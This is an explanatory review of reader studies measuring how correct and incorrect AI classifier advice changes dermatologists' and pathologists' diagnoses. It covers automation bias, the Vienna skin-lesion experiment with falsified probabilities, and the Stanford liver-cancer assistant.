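# How incorrect AI classifications mislead pathologists and dermatologists in reader studies

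## How reader studies measure the effect of AI advice

A reader study is an experiment in which clinicians, known as readers, diagnose a fixed set of medical images. The researchers already have a reference diagnosis for each case, which they treat as true. It comes from pathology, from following the patient over time or from agreement among experts. To measure how advice from artificial intelligence (AI) affects clinical judgement, the researchers compare the diagnoses that readers make without the advice (unassisted) and with it (assisted). A reading is one reader's diagnosis of one case under one of these conditions.

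Dermatology and pathology suit such experiments because diagnosis in both relies heavily on visual examination. Experiments in both specialties have found that correct advice raises accuracy and that incorrect advice leads some clinicians, including experts, to abandon a correct diagnosis. The pattern extends beyond these two fields. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) found better detection in randomised trials of image-based tasks, but sharp falls in accuracy in smaller experiments when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Whether AI advice helps more than it harms depends partly on how often the AI is right, and there is more than one way to count the gains and losses.

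### What the reader has to go on

A dermatologist who examines a mole or other pigmented lesion mainly wants to know whether it could be melanoma, a cancer of the pigment cells that can kill if it spreads. She asks whether the lesion has changed and compares it with the patient's other moles, since one that looks different from the rest is more suspicious. Then she examines it by dermoscopy, using a lit magnifier that shows structures below the surface of the skin. *Computer-Aided Decision Support for Melanoma Detection*, a 2015 comparison of two computer systems, described dermoscopy as the only widely used tool for diagnosing skin lesions. An even network of brown lines suggests a nevus, a harmless mole. Asymmetry, several colours, irregular streaks at the edge or a bluish-white haze suggest melanoma. Often she only needs to decide whether to cut the lesion out and send it to a pathologist,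 and can do so without a final diagnosis.

A pathologist examines a slice of tissue a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, usually stained with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. At low magnification she checks whether glands or cell layers have the arrangement normal for that organ, and whether cells have crossed a boundary they should not cross. At higher magnification she looks at the size and shape of the nuclei and at how many cells are dividing. For a hard case she can order further stains that mark particular proteins, or show the slide to a colleague. In many experiments she works from a whole-slide image, a high-resolution scan of the complete glass slide.

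An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that has learned from thousands of images with known diagnoses. It scores a new image for each diagnosis on its list and typically converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The reader may see only the most probable label, the probabilities as well, or a heatmap, which is a coloured overlay marking the regions that most influenced the output. The *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* compared 29 experiments from across medicine, of which 25 gave clinicians a category or a probability, often in the form of a heatmap. In 22 of them the clinicians saw no background information about the patient, so a dermatologist, for example, could not find out whether a mole had changed.

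### Sequential and crossover designs

In a sequential design, the reader answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and may change the answer immediately. In a crossover design, each reader sees every case twice, once with assistance and once without, in sessions some weeks apart. Some cases appear with assistance first and others without it first, so practice does not favour either condition. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images, pairs the sequential design with software that doctors consult after finishing their own reading, and the crossover design with software whose output is available from the start.

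The washout is the gap between crossover sessions that gives readers time to forget the cases. The FDA recommends at least four weeks, but *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a review of radiology experiments, found washouts from one week to six months. A longer gap has a drawback, because readers gain experience in the meantime and may shift their diagnostic criteria.

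The sequential design is useful because it records whether a reader changes her answer after seeing the AI's advice. If a dermatologist answers "melanoma", sees the AI's label "nevus" and changes her answer within the minute, the advice is by far the most likely cause, although a second look at the image might occasionally have had the same effect. But the procedure is a little artificial. She may defend her first answer because she has committed to it, or take less care over it because she knows the AI's advice is coming. A sequential experiment also cannot show what happens when the AI's output is on the screen from the beginning, because the reader then never forms an independent opinion.

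A crossover study can show when a reader switches from a right diagnosis to a wrong one with AI, but some of these switches would have happened without it, because people do not always give the same answer to the same image. Suppose, to invent a figure, that a pathologist reverses one in ten of her correct diagnoses when she rereads the slides a month later without AI. If she diagnoses 100 slides correctly alone, then gets 30 of them wrong when shown incorrect AI advice, she would have gotten about ten wrong anyway, and the data cannot show which ten. The difference in her overall accuracy with and without AI is still a fair estimate of the AI's effect, because her chance errors and lucky corrections affect both conditions alike.

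### The outcome table

Each case has eight possible outcomes, depending on whether the reader was right alone, whether the AI was right, and whether the reader was right with the AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020) gives enough detail to work out how often each occurred. Twelve German dermatologists each classified their own set of 100 dermoscopic images, half melanomas and half nevi, first alone and later with the AI's label, its confidence and their own earlier answer on the screen. About 94 images per dermatologist remained after a quality check, and the last column shows how these were distributed among the eight outcomes on average.

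| Reader alone | AI | Reader with AI | Outcome | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right answer kept | 52 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance: right answer dropped despite right advice | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong advice rejected | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Induced error (over-reliance) | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correction | 11 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance: right advice rejected | 14 |
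| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Correction despite wrong advice | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Still wrong | 7 |

A correction is a change from a wrong unassisted answer to a right assisted one. An induced error is a change from a right unassisted answer to a wrong assisted one after wrong AI advice. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Over-reliance can also leave a reader's score unchanged. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, she may replace her own wrong answer with a different wrong answer from the AI.

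In the German experiment, corrections outnumbered induced errors by 11 to 4, and mean accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%, still below the 81.9% the AI reached alone. The gap remained because the dermatologists rejected wrong advice on six images each but right advice on 14. The two zeros in the table are probably due in part to the set-up. The dermatologists could see their earlier answers on the screen, so they had little reason to change an answer when the AI agreed with it. In a crossover that hid the earlier answers, some readings would have fallen in those rows through ordinary variation alone.

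### What to divide by

In an invented example of ten readings, the reader alone is right on six. The AI is also right on six, though not the same six. Of the four the AI gets wrong, the reader had three right by herself, and she switches to the AI's answer on two of those. She also corrects three of her own mistakes, so she finishes with seven right instead of six.

How often the AI misled her depends on which readings are counted. Her two induced errors are 20% of all ten readings and 50% of the four with wrong advice. But the AI could only mislead her where her own answer was right and the advice was wrong. That was true of three readings, and she was misled in two of them, or 67%.

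None of these figures is a mistake. They answer different questions, and a simple product connects the first with the last:

induced errors per reading = (share of readings with the reader right and the AI wrong) × (share of those in which the reader switches)

The product is 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.2 for the invented reader and 0.10 × 0.39, or about 4% of all readings, for the German dermatologists. The 39% measures how readily the dermatologists gave way to incorrect advice, while the 4% measures how much damage this did with that particular AI and those particular images. The 4% would shrink if the AI made fewer errors, even if the dermatologists remained just as suggestible.

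Published error rates depend on which readings are in the denominator. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, an experiment with pathology experts, divided 38 induced errors by all 560 assisted readings and reported about 7%. This is not directly comparable with the 39% figure, which has a different denominator. For a 2012 doctoral thesis, Goddard gave 26 British general practitioners 20 prescribing scenarios each, with wrong computer advice in 30% of cases. The doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of all 520 cases, or about 27. But only about 156 cases carried wrong advice, and the doctors were right beforehand in about half of all cases. If that proportion also held for the cases with wrong advice, they gave up roughly a third of their initially right answers when the advice was wrong.

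### Genuine errors and planted ones

Goddard decided in advance which advice would be wrong. Other researchers run a working AI on the images and use whatever mistakes it makes. This choice affects how to interpret the errors that wrong advice causes readers to make.

Genuine errors are realistic, but they may be scarce, and they are not random. In the German experiment, each dermatologist was right and the AI wrong on only about ten images. The AI's displayed confidence averaged 33% on those images, against 75% where both were right, so the dermatologists had some warning that the AI might be wrong. They still changed their correct answers on 39% of those images. Researchers could collect more genuine errors by picking images that the AI gets wrong, but the FDA advises against choosing cases based on the software's performance.

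Planting errors gives researchers enough wrong advice to study. It also lets them show the same image with right advice to one reader and wrong advice to another, so that differences in image difficulty don't affect the comparison. But planting can make the experiment less realistic. Researchers may plant an error that no real classifier would make, attach high confidence to it, or plant so many that readers stop trusting the system. Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI to avoid bias from invented predictions and to see how pathologists respond to realistic errors. A planted-error experiment can establish that wrong advice changes diagnoses, but the number of induced errors per hundred readings depends heavily on how many wrong answers the researchers plant.

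### Automation bias, from cockpits to skin lesions

Psychologists call this behaviour automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The term comes from aviation research of the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who tested pilots in simulated flights, described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, in which the operator follows a wrong instruction from the machine. Induced errors, the main measure of automation bias in reader studies, can be of either kind. A pathologist may abandon a correct diagnosis of cancer because the AI found none, or diagnose a cancer that is not there because the AI reported one.

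In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. By design, the aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always accurate, but those with the aid still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 among students without the aid. Students with the aid did better overall, however, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

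The participants, undergraduates earning course credit, followed the aid's incorrect advice even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they put it at about 82%, when it was really 94%. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, found automation bias in experts as well as novices and reported that training and instructions did not prevent it.

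In *Do physicians value decision support?* (Dreiseitl and Binder, 2005), 52 volunteer dermatologists judged 25 images of skin lesions in a sequential design. Each physician first rated how malignant a lesion looked on a ranked scale and recommended removing or leaving it. The physician then saw the decision-support system's rating and recommendation and could revise the answer. When the system contradicted them, the physicians changed their diagnosis in 24% of cases. More experienced physicians changed their diagnosis less often, a weak but statistically significant correlation, and physicians who were confident in their first answer were significantly less likely to follow the system. Whether the system recommended removing or leaving the lesion made no detectable difference.

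That 24% is a share of all disagreements, including those in which the physician was right, so it combines corrections with induced errors. It measures how readily physicians change their diagnoses but doesn't show whether the changes helped the patient. The comparable figure in the German experiment of 2020 was 43%, or about 15 switches in 35 disagreements, of which 11 were for the better and four for the worse. The higher figure does not necessarily mean that dermatologists had become more trusting, because the two studies used different systems and images. Dreiseitl and Binder concluded that physicians were "quite susceptible" to such recommendations, and that checking the quality of the systems was therefore of primary importance.

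## The Vienna skin lesion experiment with genuine and falsified AI advice

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), a study led from the Medical University of Vienna, tested how the quality of AI advice affects physicians' diagnoses of skin lesions. The main experiment gave 302 readers genuine AI advice, and an extended one gave 155 readers some falsified advice as well. Several smaller studies dealt with situations closer to everyday practice.

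### The classifier and its readers

The classifier was a ResNet34, an image-recognition network with 34 layers. The researchers trained it on HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 dermoscopic images, to choose between seven diagnoses. They counted three as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer that rarely spreads), and a combined category of actinic keratoses and intraepithelial carcinoma (sun-related growths that are precancerous or still confined to the outer skin). The four benign diagnoses were nevi (moles), benign keratinocytic lesions (such as the warty brown growths of older skin), dermatofibromas (small fibrous lumps) and vascular lesions. These seven diagnoses cover more than 95% of the pigmented lesions that doctors see in practice, according to an earlier study from the same group, *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented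 Skin Lesions* (Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020).

The classifier correctly diagnosed 80.3% of a separate set of 1,511 test images. About 60% of those images were nevi, so this figure mostly reflects its performance on nevi. With each diagnosis weighted equally, its accuracy was 77.7%. The weighted figure is more relevant to the main experiment, because readers there saw equal numbers of each diagnosis.

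The researchers recruited readers through the mailing lists and social media of the International Society of Dermoscopy. The 302 participants came from 41 countries and included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. They worked on DermaChallenge, a website that turns diagnosis into a game, and had to take screening tests that checked whether their skill matched the experience they claimed.

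Each batch contained 28 images, four of each diagnosis. The design was sequential, and each image came with one of four kinds of advice. The researchers spread the kinds evenly over the diagnoses, so each kind appeared with about seven images per batch. In all, they collected 512 completed tests and 13,428 readings. That is plenty for estimating averages across readers, but there were only about 11 readings per person for each kind of advice, so estimates of an individual reader's gain or loss are very noisy.

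### Four kinds of advice

Three of the four displays came from the same network. The fourth, which used no AI, showed how 511 human readers in an earlier study had voted.

| Advice | What the reader saw | Mean time to answer | Gain in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI multiclass probabilities | A percentage for each of the seven diagnoses | 4.6 seconds | Yes, from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| AI malignancy probability | One percentage for all malignant diagnoses together | 5.2 seconds | None |
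| AI image retrieval | The four most similar known images from each diagnosis | 16.5 seconds | None |
| Crowd probabilities | The share of earlier readers who chose each diagnosis | 4.5 seconds | Yes |

Multiclass probabilities helped because the reader had to choose one of seven diagnoses, and the display gave a probability for each. A malignancy probability of 84% does not help a reader choose between melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, since both are malignant. A low probability does not help with the choice between a nevus and a dermatofibroma either, since both are benign.

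Readers did take the malignancy probability into account. When they switched between a benign and a malignant diagnosis, their average cutoff was below 25%, so even a fairly small risk of cancer was enough to change their minds. A low cutoff is sensible when a missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy. But the experiment scored specific diagnoses, so a reader who changed "nevus" to "basal cell carcinoma" when the lesion was a melanoma got no credit for recognising that it was malignant. Tschandl and colleagues accept that this kind of advice may suit a simpler decision, such as whether to take a biopsy.

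For image retrieval, the software compared the network's internal description of the new image with its descriptions of the training images and displayed the four closest matches from every category. Readers therefore always saw four melanomas and four nevi, whatever the lesion was, and had to judge for themselves which category it resembled most. This took about three times as long as an unassisted diagnosis, which averaged 5.6 seconds, and readers enlarged fewer of the thumbnails as the experiment went on. A display that ranked the diagnoses by similarity might have worked better, and the researchers leave open whether other forms of retrieval would help.

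According to the paper's abstract, diagnosis with good AI support is more accurate than either the AI or physicians alone. That is doubtful for individual readers, whose assisted accuracy of 77.0% is practically the same as the 77.7% expected from the classifier alone on evenly mixed batches. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports a similar result with a newer classifier on the same platform and test images. With multiclass probabilities, 41 clinicians improved from 69% to 80%, while the classifier alone reached 81%.

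### Experience and confidence

The least experienced readers gained the most from the AI's probabilities, but the relation was weak. The correlation between experience and net gain was −0.18, so experience accounted for only about 3% of the variation between readers. Some of that weakness must come from the small number of images per person, which would make even a strong relation look weaker. The trend was clearer in the 2025 experiment, which grouped clinicians by their scores on introductory tests instead of their years of practice. Accuracy rose by 17% in the least skilled group, 12% in the middle group and 6% in the most skilled group.

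Experts, defined as readers with more than ten years of dermoscopy experience, benefited from the AI only when they were unsure. The researchers did not ask readers how confident they were, but counted an answer as confident if the reader gave it faster than her own average. The experts' net gain was 13.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 20.6) for slow answers and −0.7 points (−6.8 to 5.4) for fast ones. Tschandl and colleagues concluded that an expert who is confident in her diagnosis should ignore the AI or not consult it.

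The rule is plausible, but it rests on 15 experts, and the interval for confident answers includes both a useful gain and a real loss. Confident experts did respond to the advice. When their fast answer differed from the AI's top diagnosis, they changed it 29.8% of the time, compared with 53.9% for slow answers. Since the net effect on confident answers was only −0.7, corrections and induced errors must have roughly cancelled out.

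Speed is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for confidence, because a fast answer may reflect a confident reader or just an easy image, and timing alone can't show which. In the earlier study on the platform, Rinner and colleagues found that experts were right on 74.1% of their fast answers and 55.6% of their slow ones. About a quarter of the experts' fast answers were therefore wrong. An expert who followed the rule strictly would protect her right answers from bad advice, but she would also lose any chance of having those mistakes corrected.

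Overall, the 302 readers changed their diagnoses less often when they were confident (14.7%) than when they were not (37.5%). The least experienced readers, however, tended to accept contradictory advice even when they had answered quickly.

### When readers switched

Readers also responded to the pattern of the AI's probabilities. In about 1,300 readings, the reader's first diagnosis differed from the AI's top one. Readers changed their diagnosis in roughly half of these, nearly always to the AI's top one. When they kept their own diagnosis, it was usually one the AI had ranked second or third.

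Readers also switched answers more often when the gap between the AI's probabilities was wide. Suppose a reader has answered "nevus". If the AI then gives melanoma 48% and nevus 44%, her answer is still plausible and she has little reason to change it. If the AI gives melanoma 92% and nevus 3%, the output clearly contradicts her answer.

This is a reasonable way to use a classifier whose answers are more likely to be right when their percentages are high. But it makes wrong answers with high percentages the most dangerous kind, and the researchers created such answers for their extended experiment.

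### Falsifying the advice

The researchers started with the classifier's genuine output. If the correct diagnosis had the highest probability, they rearranged the probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis ranked first. In an invented example, the classifier gives an image of a melanoma 85% for melanoma, 10% for nevus and 1% for dermatofibroma, with the rest spread over the other categories. If dermatofibroma is randomly chosen, the reader sees dermatofibroma at 85% and melanoma near the bottom. The researchers did not alter the image, and nothing on the screen marked the advice as unusual.

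According to the paper's Methods, the extended test had one image for every diagnosis with unaltered probabilities, two images with shuffled probabilities, and eight images from a telemedicine study. This most naturally means a test of 17 images, two of them falsified, but it could also mean 14 falsified images, two for each diagnosis. If there were only two, a reader who took the test once could only score 0%, 50% or 100% on them, which limits what can be concluded about individuals.

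The 155 readers' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5% with unaltered advice and fell by a median of 6.3% with falsified advice. Both changes were far larger than chance would explain. Readers at every level of experience were susceptible to the falsified advice, although the group with more than ten years of practice had only 14 members. In their blog post about the experiment, *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler called it "a bit scary" that people did worse with faulty AI than with none.

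The two medians come from different kinds of test. The unaltered advice included the classifier's ordinary mistakes, so the 9.5% gain is net of the errors those mistakes caused. The falsified advice was always wrong, so readers had almost nothing to gain on those images, and the loss consists mostly of induced errors. Subtracting 6.3 from 9.5 would therefore be meaningless, and a separate calculation is needed to find how often a classifier can fail before its advice does more harm than good.

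In the main experiment, readers without AI were right on about 64% of images. If the same held for the images with falsified advice, a loss of 6.3 percentage points would mean that they gave up about one in ten of their right answers. The German dermatologists in the other 2020 experiment gave up 39% of theirs when their AI was wrong. The comparison is shaky because the Vienna figure is a median over readers who each saw few falsified images, and the mean could be quite different. The Vienna readers might have resisted wrong advice better because it was often less plausible. The German experiment offered only melanoma and nevus, so the wrong label was always a serious possibility. In Vienna, the wrong label was drawn at random from six diagnoses and would often have been implausible, such as a vascular lesion for an ordinary brown mole.

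### Falsified errors and genuine ones

The Vienna result may overstate or understate the harm from a real classifier's mistakes, depending on how falsified errors differ from genuine ones. One difference is confidence. *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023) examined a classifier closely related to the Vienna one. It was trained on the same images and misclassified 298 of the same 1,511 test images, giving it the same 80.3% accuracy.

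The Vienna experiment measured the model's uncertainty as entropy, which is zero bits when a single diagnosis has all the probability and one bit when two diagnoses have half each. The median over all test images was 0.30 bits, about the entropy of a 95% to 5% split. Where the model was wrong, the median was 1.13 bits, roughly the entropy of three diagnoses at 70%, 22% and 8%. The percentages therefore usually showed more uncertainty when the model made a genuine mistake, while falsified advice had the lopsided percentages of a correct answer. Since readers switched more often when the gap between percentages was wide, falsified advice should have been more persuasive than a genuine mistake.

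An experiment outside medicine had a similar result. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to recognise cities from photographs with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 70% for one group and 80% for another. Participants relied on its incorrect suggestions 28% of the time in the first group and 41% in the second, and most people in the second group never noticed that the stated confidence was inflated.

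Barata and colleagues also tried to make their model less overconfident by retraining it with rewards and penalties that dermatologists had set for right and wrong diagnoses of each condition. The retrained model made 333 mistakes instead of 298, but it was less certain when it was wrong, with a median uncertainty of 1.81 bits. In a reader study, 89 dermatologists were right 68.0% of the time alone, 75.3% with the original model and 79.9% with the retrained one. Less overconfidence may explain part of this improvement, but the retrained model also recognised 79.5% of melanomas, compared with 61.4% for the original, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that.

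A falsified error, however, is often easier to spot than a genuine one. The researchers altered only outputs that had been right, so the classifier had done well on those images, and people tend to do well on the same images. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets of human and AI decisions, two of them on skin cancer, and found strong signs that genuine AI errors are concentrated on cases that also mislead people. When an AI was wrong and one person disagreed with it, a second person judging the case independently rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

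Real model errors are also more plausible than falsified ones. The original model in Barata and colleagues' study missed nearly four melanomas in ten, and the main improvement after retraining came from melanomas it had previously labelled as nevi, a mistake any dermatologist might make. In the Vienna experiment, falsified labels were assigned at random, so a melanoma would be labelled "nevus" only one time in six.

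Readers are also usually right about easy images without help, so falsified advice on these images creates many more opportunities for induced errors than the same number of genuine mistakes would. This is true even if readers resist each piece of falsified advice more successfully.

Blatant mistakes may also change how readers treat the rest of the advice. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier experiments in which people thought a system was less accurate after it failed on an easy task than after it failed on a hard one. If the Vienna readers noticed that the AI had called a plain mole a vascular lesion, they may have discounted its next suggestion even if it was correct. The median gain from unaltered advice in the extended experiment was smaller than the mean gain of 13.3 percentage points in the main one, but this is only weak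 evidence of such an effect because the readers and the test were different.

Tschandl and colleagues suggest that readers who trust an AI enough to benefit from it will also follow its mistakes, but they did not vary trust themselves. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, the researchers deliberately built trust by giving 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions before a further 40, of which 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. These figures don't include a comparison with no advice, but the drop is still so much steeper than in Vienna that planted errors clearly don't have the same effect in every study. Their effect depends on what readers have seen beforehand and how believable the errors are.

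For these reasons, the 6.3% loss is a poor estimate of how much an ordinary misclassification harms readers' performance. The falsified output is closer to what a software fault that mixed up the labels or a malicious attack would produce, and attacks were one of the dangers the researchers had in mind. Measuring the effect of ordinary mistakes requires using those a classifier makes by itself, as a Stanford group did with liver cancer. The Vienna experiment does establish that AI advice can both help and harm the same readers on the same platform, and that long experience does not guarantee protection against the harm.

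### From the website to patients

The setting also limits the results. The readers were volunteers, so they were probably more interested in dermoscopy than most doctors. Many may have answered on a phone, since phones accounted for 57% of visits in the earlier study of the platform. They spent about five seconds on each diagnosis, with no patient to question or examine and nothing at stake beyond their score. The test images excluded controversial cases with ambiguous pathology reports. Each diagnosis appeared equally often, so dermatofibromas made up a seventh of the main experiment but only about 3% of the full test set. These limitations don't mean that the game created the automation bias. Doctors seeing patients might check more carefully, or they might be busier and check less.

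After reviewers at *Nature Medicine* pressed for a closer connection to clinical practice, the researchers added several studies. One used 1,521 photographs that 93 people at high risk of skin cancer had taken of their own lesions. The classifier's rate of correct diagnoses was 53.9% on these photographs, compared with 76.2% on the standard images. The set included poor-quality pictures and lesions without pigment, neither of which was in the classifier's training data. This is a more realistic example of faulty AI than random relabelling, because the classifier became less reliable when the images changed.

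The AI still did fairly well at sorting patients by risk. The researchers flagged a patient if any of their photographs had a malignancy probability of at least 17%, a cutoff they took from how readers behaved in the main experiment. This picked out 95.2% of patients with skin cancer and correctly cleared 59.2% of the others. On single photographs the AI caught only 58.7% of malignancies, so the better result for patients came from having several pictures of most lesions. However, the set contained no melanomas and few cancers of any kind. On a selection of the pigmented lesions, AI advice also brought the least experienced readers up to the level of experts.

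To test second opinions, the researchers went back to eight dermatologists and three residents who had examined patients in person some months earlier. They showed the physicians images of 79 of those lesions, along with the patient's age and sex, the site of the lesion and the AI's probabilities, but didn't tell them that the patients had been their own. In 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions (15.5%), the physicians switched from cutting the lesion out to monitoring it. They made no more such switches for malignant lesions, where the change would be dangerous. Their rate of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%.

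Those seven decisions could have spared patients an operation, but the design makes it hard to credit the AI with all of them. There was no comparison group of physicians who reconsidered the same cases without AI, and people change their minds on a second look anyway. The sample also contained only lesions that had been cut out, so decisions had much more room to shift away from surgery than towards it. The researchers described the exercise as retrospective and said that regulations had prevented them from starting a prospective trial in the time available.

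### Using the AI without showing its answer

Two of the Vienna studies used the classifier without showing readers its answers, so those answers couldn't mislead them. The first grew out of the finding that readers' accuracy on actinic keratoses and intraepithelial carcinoma rose by 31.5 percentage points with AI probabilities, the largest gain for any single diagnosis. Heatmaps showed that the classifier drew more on the skin around the lesion for this diagnosis than for others. This made sense to the researchers because chronic sun damage causes actinic keratoses and is always present in the surrounding skin. Human readers, however, tend to concentrate on the lesion itself.

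The researchers then taught 189 medical students to use the clue, sun damage in the background. The students diagnosed 25 images before the lesson and the same images again after it. Correct diagnoses of actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and overall accuracy rose from 55.2% to 59.1%. Six of the 25 images were actinic keratoses, so the improvement on those accounts for about 3.6 percentage points, nearly all of the overall rise. Practice alone would probably have improved the other diagnoses too, which suggests that the lesson caused the gain. However, the students had just been told what to look for, and the study did not test whether they remembered it later.

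The other approach was to average the AI's probabilities with the vote shares of several readers. For each of 600 images, the researchers repeatedly drew three to five unassisted answers at random and took the most common one as the group's diagnosis. Single readers were right 64.8% of the time on average, groups 73.7%, and the classifier 76.9%. The researchers then averaged each group's vote shares with the AI's probabilities. For example, if three of four readers say nevus and one says melanoma, the shares are 75% and 25%. If the AI gives nevus 20% and melanoma 75%, the averages are 47.5% and 50%, so the combined diagnosis is melanoma. This method was right 81.0% of the time, the best result in the paper and the clearest case of people and AI together outperforming the AI alone.

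Berger and colleagues tested a less labor-intensive version of the idea, in which one person and the AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

The procedure did better because it accepted more of the AI's correct advice, even though it also accepted more of its mistakes. In disagreements where the AI was right, the independent second person sided with it 71% of the time, while people who received the same correct advice accepted it only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person overruled it in only 47% of cases, while people who had already formed a correct opinion kept it in 80% of cases after seeing the wrong advice. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases overall, the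 additional correct answers outweighed the additional errors.

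## The Stanford liver cancer experiment

Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, gave 11 pathologists at Stanford University Medical Center an AI assistant for telling apart the two most common cancers that start in the liver. Its wrong suggestions were all the classifier's own mistakes, unlike the falsified advice in Vienna. Overall, the pathologists were slightly more accurate with the assistant, though the difference could easily be due to chance. They did much better than alone when the assistant was right and much worse when it was wrong.

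### Telling the two cancers apart

Hepatocellular carcinoma develops from hepatocytes, the cells that make up most of the liver, and accounts for about 70% of cancers that start in the liver. Cholangiocarcinoma develops from the lining of the bile ducts and accounts for about 15%. Pathologists can usually tell them apart when the tumour is well differentiated, meaning it still resembles the tissue it came from. Hepatocellular carcinoma cells then look like hepatocytes and grow in plates or cords, while cholangiocarcinoma forms glands, often surrounded by dense, scar-like tissue.

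These patterns have many exceptions. *Recommendations on maximising the clinical value of tissue* (Kendall, Overi and colleagues, 2024) presents the agreed views of 59 pathologists from 28 countries. According to the paper, some cholangiocarcinomas are solid and poorly differentiated instead of glandular, and a needle biopsy can miss the scar-like tissue. Some hepatocellular carcinomas also contain fibrous tissue. Less differentiated tumours have fewer features that help distinguish the two cancers.

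A pathologist in doubt can order stains for particular proteins. *Clinically Uncertain Liver Masses*, a guide to such cases, recommends at least one marker of liver cells (HepPar1 or arginase-1) together with CK7 and CK19, which are typical of bile ducts. The stains help, but Kendall and colleagues warn that the results are not conclusive. Poorly differentiated hepatocellular carcinomas often lose the liver markers, and a minority of hepatocellular carcinomas have the bile duct markers. Staining also uses up tissue that laboratories need for genetic tests, so the guide advises against routine panels of stains.

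Stains also take time, and pathologists choose which ones to order based on their first impression of an ordinary slide. Kiani and colleagues were thinking of after-hours consultations during surgery, when the pathologist on duty may specialise in a different organ.

The distinction matters for transplantation because surgeons have long offered new livers to patients with early hepatocellular carcinoma but rarely to those with cholangiocarcinoma. *Transplant Oncology in Evolution* (Abdelhakeem, O'donnell and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual limits for hepatocellular carcinoma as one tumour of up to 5 cm, or up to three tumours of no more than 3 cm each. Within those limits, 60% to 80% of patients survive five years and fewer than 10% have a recurrence.

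They also describe 44 patients who received transplants for presumed hepatocellular carcinoma but whose removed livers contained cholangiocarcinoma or a mixture of the two cancers. The cancer returned in 36.4% of them, compared with 10.8% of 574 patients who did have hepatocellular carcinoma. *Outcomes of Liver Transplantation in Incidental Intrahepatic Cholangiocarcinoma and Combined Hepatocellular-Cholangiocarcinoma* (Ma, Xia and Sha, 2025) covers 28 such patients in Shanghai, followed for a median of 63 months, of whom 13 died of a recurrence.

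The transplant rules have loosened since 2020. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which allocates donor organs in the United States, now recommends considering some patients with cholangiocarcinoma for higher priority on the waiting list. Under OPTN's *National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Updates Related to Transplant Oncology* (2024), the patient must have cirrhosis and a single inoperable tumour of no more than 3 cm that has been stable for six months. A biopsy must also have proved the diagnosis, so eligibility still depends on the pathologist. The Stanford slides, however, came from surgically removed tumours, which show far more tissue than a needle biopsy does.

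### The assistant

The classifier was a DenseNet, an image-recognition network in which every layer receives the output of all the layers before it. *Deep Learning for the Digital Pathologic Diagnosis of Cholangiocarcinoma and Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Uyumazturk, Kiani and colleagues, 2019), a preprint of the study, adds that the network had 121 layers and had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers then used 70 whole-slide images from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive, with 35 of each cancer. They trained the network on 20, adjusted its settings on 24 and checked it on the other 26.

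A whole-slide image is too large for such a network, so the researchers cut 1,000 small squares, or patches, from the tumour areas of each training slide. The resulting 20,000 patches came from only 20 tumours, and patches from the same tumour tend to look alike. The researchers trained 50 versions of the network, kept the ten that did best on the 24 tuning slides and chose the one that scored highest on the last 26. It classified 23 of those 26 correctly, or 88.5%. This figure is probably slightly too high, since they chose the network for its score on the same slides. On new slides from Stanford, its accuracy was 84.2%.

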